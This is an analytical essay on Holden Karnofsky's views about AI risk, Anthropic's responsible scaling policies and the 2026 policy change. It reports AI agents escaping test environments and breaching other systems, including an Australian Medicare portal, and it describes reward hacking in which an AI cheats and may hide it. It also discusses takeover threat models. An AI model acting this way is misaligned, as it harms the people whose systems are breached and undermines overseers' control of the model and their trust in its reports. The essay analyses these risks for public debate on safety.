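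Karnofsky argued that the risks from AI are not independent, because AIs that help with one problem can help with the others. He also expected that most failures would not end civilisation, just as the harms of the industrial revolution did not. His first argument is convincing for problems that more research can solve, but it is weaker for power grabs, because a would-be dictator would also want obedient and capable AI.

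### Close to zero, but probably fine

When Wiblin asked in #226 how far the world was from a rational response to advanced AI, Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of it "probably pretty close to a 0" out of 10. He would have been happy for people to race ahead with almost any other technology and fix problems as they appeared. But he said AI might be the second species ever able to transform the world, and companies were building it as fast as they could to make money.

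About half a year before the interview, he had privately circulated a document titled "Less Dignity, More Hope". The "less dignity" part referred to politics. In 2023, leading researchers and the heads of the top AI companies had signed a letter about the risk of extinction, and Britain had held an international summit. Since then, he said, even moderate attempts at regulation had met "incredible hostility".

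The hope came mainly from the pace at which AI had developed. He recalled a chart, used by Nick Bostrom among others, that placed a bird, a chimp, a "village idiot" and Einstein along a line of intelligence. The last two were so close together that AI seemed bound to pass both in quick succession. Karnofsky considered the chart "falsified" because he thought AI had passed the village idiot by 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4, and that researchers had since had more than two years to study systems that were interesting but not yet able to take over. AI's rapid progress in mathematics in 2026 suggests that this period may not last much longer, but it has still given researchers far more time than the chart implied.

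In its summary of the interview, 80,000 Hours writes that Karnofsky puts "roughly 50/50 odds" on things going well even if humanity remains reckless. Karnofsky himself said that "we'll probably get a happy ending even if we do a horrible job", and called this a subjective guess. That sounds a little better than even, but he had just said he didn't know whether a happy ending was easier to imagine than a sad one, so the summary seems fair.

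Karnofsky said the odds of a good outcome should be "more than 50/50" in a narrower case, where well-behaved AIs controlled most of the resources. He was responding to Wiblin's fear that the most reckless company might decide the outcome, however careful the others were. He pointed out that the rule of law mostly survives even though criminals break rules that the police must follow. This is a reasonable starting point, although history is a slightly biased guide, because if a small group had already destroyed everything, nobody would be here to study it. Wiblin's strongest counterexample was biological weapons, where a few attackers might defeat many defenders.

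Humanity can score near zero and still have decent odds, because the score measures only its effort, while the odds also depend on how hard the problem turns out to be. Suppose careful handling would give a 90% chance of a good outcome and the present race gives 55%. Success is still likely, but the race has lowered the chance of it by 35 percentage points. Karnofsky thought the world was taking far more risk with AI than it takes in any other area. He said that if everyone agreed with him, the world would probably pause development until companies could make a strong case that going further was safe.

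These odds are also separate from the 50/50 chance he gave of a capabilities explosion once AI matches human researchers. He thought an explosion could end well if the more careful companies reached it first.

### Which threats mattered most

In 2025 Karnofsky put automated research at the top of his list because he regarded research as humanity's "superpower". He thought that people run the planet because they invent things, and that whoever controls a vast number of AI researchers could gain a decisive advantage in the same way.

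Karnofsky thought that either AIs or a person might take over. He guessed that a human takeover was somewhat less likely than an AI takeover, perhaps not by much, and probably worse if it happened, because humans are more likely to be vindictive. It could happen if a reckless head of state handed the military over to AI before anyone else did, or if somebody at an AI company made its systems secretly loyal to them. He put the chance of a permanent human takeover well below 50%, but he thought people worried about AI had given it too little attention. He emphasized this risk more than he had in 2023, though he still put misalignment first.

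He also took biological weapons seriously. In 2018, a major pandemic was one of his top guesses for what might wipe out humanity within 50 years. In 2023 he said he did not trust defenders to keep up, because publishing dangerous research does not give the world one person designing a countermeasure for every person designing a pandemic. He saw biological weapons mainly as a danger from human misuse, and they played a much smaller part in his picture of an AI takeover than in most other accounts he had read.

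He thought people overrated mass persuasion. A million extra experts in persuasion would probably achieve little, whereas adding that many scientists to a field would speed it up. Campaigns spend heavily on changing votes and find only tiny effects. He suspected that studies in which AI shifts opinions a great deal mostly cover topics people haven't thought about and don't act on. AI companions worried him much more. If 1% or 10% of the population became totally loyal to one, humans could find it much harder to stay in charge.

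Cyberattacks were the threat he found least compelling. He and analysts at GovAI, an AI governance research group, had looked for past harms that AI might make worse, but their list did not impress him. Remote attacks on power or water systems were rare, and operators usually restarted things by hand within hours. Even Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine had done "underwhelming" damage. Email fraud was a real problem, but he expected AI to increase it gradually. Defenders could also use AI to find and fix flaws first, or take precautions they now skip because of the inconvenience.

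Precedent explains only part of the ranking, since Karnofsky admitted that a biological attack able to threaten civilisation was also theoretical. Defence explains more of it, because people can patch software or disconnect a machine far more easily than they can stop a pandemic.

### The cyber incidents of 2026

Events soon tested his judgement. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. According to Reuters, both companies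 had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

All of this is consistent with Karnofsky's view that attacks might become more frequent and his doubt that any single one would be catastrophic. The Medicare breach was not a catastrophe. But less than a year and a half without one is weak evidence about rare disasters, especially while AI is improving so quickly.

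Defenders responded much as he predicted, though this caused some problems. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), the Associated Press described organisations rushing to patch flaws that AI had found. Rushed patching can cause failures, and the US director of national intelligence blamed it for an outage at the National Security Agency.

The incidents are more worrying as evidence about control. Karnofsky's doubts about cyberattacks were mostly about how much damage hacking could do, whoever did it. Here the companies' own agents escaped the environments meant to contain them, which bears on misalignment, the risk he ranked first. The Medicare breach also recalls his warning at the start of #226 that an AI could cause a disaster without anyone realising that AI was responsible, because many business customers have their records deleted immediately.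 People did find out about the breach, but Australia's government didn't hear of it for three months.

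## What he thought should be done

In 2018 Karnofsky mainly wanted to pay people to study AI safety. He said in the interview Wiblin and Harris published that plenty of academics were making AI more effective, but he wished there were "more of a field" around making it reliable and safe. Open Philanthropy therefore turned to *field building*, funding researchers, students and institutions until a subject becomes an established area of work.

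Karnofsky warned that people trying to create a field can stunt it, as a report by his colleague Luke Muehlhauser had described. His examples were nanotechnology and, as far as he could remember, cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Enthusiasts had stirred up press coverage before they had strong ties to scientists, and the subjects became almost impossible to work on at a university. Scientists decide who gets tenure, so he thought it unwise to set the media against them.

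He also wanted influence inside AI companies, because he thought the leading laboratories would affect how everyone else treated safety. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined its board, where he stayed for four years. In the July 2025 interview on 80,000 Hours, Wiblin estimated that OpenAI had kept perhaps 40% of its early promises and said many people felt duped. Karnofsky replied that he had opinions about this but did not want to share them on the podcast, and he did not name any decisions that his board seat had changed.

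### Vigilance, then a playbook

Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" essays gave readers almost nothing to do, which he later called "the lamest part". He wrote a "Call to vigilance" rather than a call to action, in effect asking readers to follow the news and wait for an opportunity. In episode #110, he advised people to develop an aptitude, such as research, communication or running organisations, and get very good at it, so that they would be useful when the opportunity came.

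The work that did exist was frustrating. People either theorised about AI systems nobody had built yet or tried to persuade others to care, and they could rarely tell whether they were succeeding. Karnofsky said this made it hard to create a good culture at Open Philanthropy, because praise for a colleague's work was little more than an opinion.

By 2023 he had a playbook with four parts:

- Alignment research, to learn how to build AI systems that do what their makers intend and how to check that they do.
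- Standards and monitoring, so that companies test for dangerous abilities and have to respond when they find them.
- A successful and careful AI lab, which can study the most capable models and show rivals that caution is affordable.
- Information security, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run it without any of its safeguards. The makers also lose most of their chance to slow down.

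Two years later he was much keener on alignment research. At Open Philanthropy he had been willing to fund it but had not expected much from it, and now he wanted to "shovel people into it". He had also begun to worry less about theft of AI models and more about sabotage. If ten companies have equally good models and three become impossible to steal from, a thief can still steal from one of the other seven. But if attackers secretly tamper with seven of the models and the other three companies keep them out, the world still has three AI systems it can rely on.

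### Work with a clear result

In episode #226, Karnofsky called the new opportunities *well-scoped object-level work*, meaning safety tasks with a clear goal and a way to check whether they succeeded. 80,000 Hours counted 39 such projects in the interview.

One of his examples is reward hacking, in which an AI cheats to appear to have completed a task. Training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so an AI that cheats against instructions and gets away with it may learn to ignore instructions in general. Researchers can instead tell it during training that cheating is allowed, so that cheating breaks no rule, and then tell it that cheating is not allowed when people start using it for real work. Karnofsky said this "apparently somewhat works". Researchers can count how often the AI cheats, although a low count might mean that it has learned to hide its cheating. He thought the AIs of 2025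 were still unreliable enough that researchers could put some limits on that possibility.

Other projects need no machine learning. One is to keep enough records to investigate a disaster, even when business customers want their data deleted. Karnofsky suggested storing the records securely for a limited time, or giving customers extra usage if they agree to share some data. He also wanted companies to work out how to treat AI systems decently, for example by letting them end a conversation.

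He was far less sure that any one project would do good in the long run. Alignment research might give people false confidence, or help a dictator control an AI. Wiblin suggested a person's work might have a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing harm, and Karnofsky thought even that was too optimistic. He still believed doubling all the work on AI safety would probably help, because some of the errors would cancel out.

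The arithmetic supports him if the errors are independent. With 10,000 equally important projects, each 51% likely to help and 49% likely to do equal harm, the total effect would be positive about 98% of the time. But people in a small field read the same essays and share many assumptions. If one is wrong, adding people increases the damage.

### The case for a careful company

Karnofsky joined Anthropic to advise it on preparing for risks from advanced AI. He named three ways in which a frontier AI company can reduce those risks:

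1. It can develop safety measures and make them so cheap that other companies adopt them.
2. It can attract talented staff by being responsible, which pushes rivals to become more responsible too.
3. It can tell the world how powerful AI systems behave, both in tests and in ordinary use.

Wiblin doubted that a company could pay for all this and still keep up with its competitors. Karnofsky had worried about the same thing a few years earlier, but thought things had gone better than he expected. Many of Anthropic's best people had joined because they wanted to work on safety, so spending on safety partly paid for itself. Research could also make a safeguard cheap, as it had solar power. Still, he called it "a very strong possibility" that fiercer competition would eventually leave companies with nothing to spare for safety, and he did not know whether Anthropic would still be at the frontier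 in a few years.

His model for changing the other companies was a campaign in which advocates with money from Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food chains to promise to sell only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters were sometimes enough to get a promise, and he thought companies had kept about half of their promises, maybe more. Laws would have done more for the hens, but companies were much easier to influence than governments. He considered the campaign the foundation's most successful programme. It worked because the change cost companies little and helped the animals substantially.

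Karnofsky admitted that AI companies are bigger than food companies and probably better at ignoring protesters. People would also have to invent a cheap measure that clearly makes AI safer, the equivalent of the cage-free egg. Wiblin pointed out that when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started calling itself Hitler, the company carried on despite wide press coverage. Karnofsky replied that some food companies had never improved either.

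A deeper difference is that a hen that leaves its cage is better off whatever happens on other farms, while a safeguard at one AI company may achieve little if the disaster starts at another. Karnofsky answered that well-behaved AIs with most of the world's resources would probably contain the other AIs. The comparison with eggs therefore holds only if partial progress on AI safety is worth something, which the most pessimistic people in the field deny.

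### What responsible scaling policies were for

In 2023 Karnofsky helped develop the idea of a *responsible scaling policy* (RSP) with the researcher Paul Christiano and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. An RSP is a company's published plan for the protections it will have in place when its AI reaches given capabilities. For example, if an AI could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, the company would have to make it hard to *jailbreak*, or trick into giving forbidden help. If the company could not provide the protections, it would aim to pause.

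Many people took this as a promise to stop even if every rival carried on. Karnofsky said that he and METR had never meant that. METR's original proposal let a company continue if its rivals were pressing ahead dangerously and it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger. The company would have to admit openly that its own work was no longer safe. The policies were supposed to make companies develop protections quickly and to give regulators a tested model to copy.

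By July 2025 he thought these policies had partly succeeded. Anthropic's security team got more staff after telling the company that it could not otherwise comply with its policy. The policy also led Anthropic to put serious effort into Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make jailbreaking much harder. Most of the AI regulation that had passed or looked likely to pass borrowed heavily from such policies.

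But companies had also made promises that he now found unreasonable. Some required strong protection against the theft of model weights partly because of lone terrorists, who would be unlikely to have the resources to steal and run a model. He and METR had expected companies to revise their policies often, yet people treated each revision as a betrayal. He told Wiblin that the next generation of policies needed to "get rid of some of this unilateral pause stuff". He thought a company that stopped while others went ahead would give up its influence without reducing the danger much.

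When Wiblin asked Karnofsky what would make him pause, he said, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, that no level of capability would be enough on its own. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it wanted to. If it might be able to take over and might want to, but nobody could tell, he would ask what a pause could achieve. It might frighten governments into acting, or rivals might dismiss it and carry on.

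### The promise Anthropic dropped

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the implied promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the drafting. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

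Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its plans for itself differ most on AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the AI is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself plans to attempt ambitious security research, monitor all its important AI development, test the AI's behaviour systematically, and publish the findings with an outside review. It does not promise to show that the danger is low before continuing.

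Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections, it will wait, if necessary, until its own protections match theirs. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, and the latest version still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors. These promises may rarely apply, because companies keep their best models and their safeguards partly secret.

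Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, defended the change in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy seemed to require Anthropic to protect its future models from hackers working for governments. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. He wrote that people work best towards goals that are ambitious but achievable, and that this goal had made planning abstract and half-hearted.

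He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models had not reached the dangerous levels, since the opposite conclusion could have forced the company to stop. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* likewise lists this perverse incentive among the reasons for the change. The problem is real, but removing the penalty for a frightening result also means the company has to do less when it gets one. Under the new policy, its board and a separate trust must approve any decision to go ahead that it justifies largely by the risks its rivals pose anyway.

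His best evidence concerned biological and chemical weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected the same uncertainty to last a long time for other dangers, and feared that a company that paused during it would look like the boy who cried wolf. His own rule for pausing therefore demands little, because the only case in which he was sure he would pause requires evidence he expected to be unavailable for years.

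Critics were angrier about the broken promise than about the reasoning. Replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, one reader wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who promised what. He blamed Anthropic for giving the impression that the commitment was binding, but pointed out that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

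The new policy supports the critics on one important point, stating that the old one committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its models acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The criticism applies less to Karnofsky himself, who had written about escape clauses for years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Karnofsky had also warned Wiblin's listeners in 2025 that anyone who trusted an AI company because of such a policy would be disappointed.

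### Should worried people leave?

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. The next month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a public statement criticising Anthropic. Some readers had already turned against the company when it dropped its promise. One reader, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that frontier developers have a duty to create the political will for a pause by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. The reader wrote that if incentives were forcing Anthropic to abandon things that help humanity survive, it should be "screaming from the rooftops".

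Wiblin had raised related worries with Karnofsky in 2025. He worried that Anthropic had absorbed many of the people who cared most about safety, who might otherwise have worked elsewhere. Most of their effort could go into keeping pace with competitors, he suggested, and their shares in the company could distort their judgement. His case grew stronger in 2026, when Anthropic gave up a demanding promise before ever having to stop because of it.

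Karnofsky's best reply is that the race would go on without these people, and that the remaining companies would have fewer safety measures to copy. This argument works only if copying reduces the other companies' risk enough to offset the risk the careful company adds. In an invented example, five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If the most careful company closes and nothing else changes, that chance falls to 7.8%. But if losing its example raises the risk from each of the other four to 2.5%, the total returns to 9.6%.

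In this example, the careful company has to cut each rival's risk by a fifth to make up for the risk it adds. The required cut is smaller if the company is much safer than its rivals, and larger if competing with it makes them hurry. Other companies have copied some safety work. Almost all have policies modelled on RSPs, and they widely use training methods meant to make AI behave better. It is unknown whether this has cut the danger by anything like a fifth, and Karnofsky acknowledged that some people see the training methods as commercial improvements that do little for safety.

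A single employee faces a different choice, because their departure would not close the company. Karnofsky suggested that of every ten talented people who care about safety, eight or nine should join the most responsible company they can find, so that being responsible helps with recruiting. One or two could try to improve a worse company. He also observed that companies tend to replace departing safety staff with people who had been making AI more capable. He offered this as a reason to hesitate before joining a company one distrusts, but it is also an argument for leaving one, because a resignation may slow the company down a little while the safety work still gets done.
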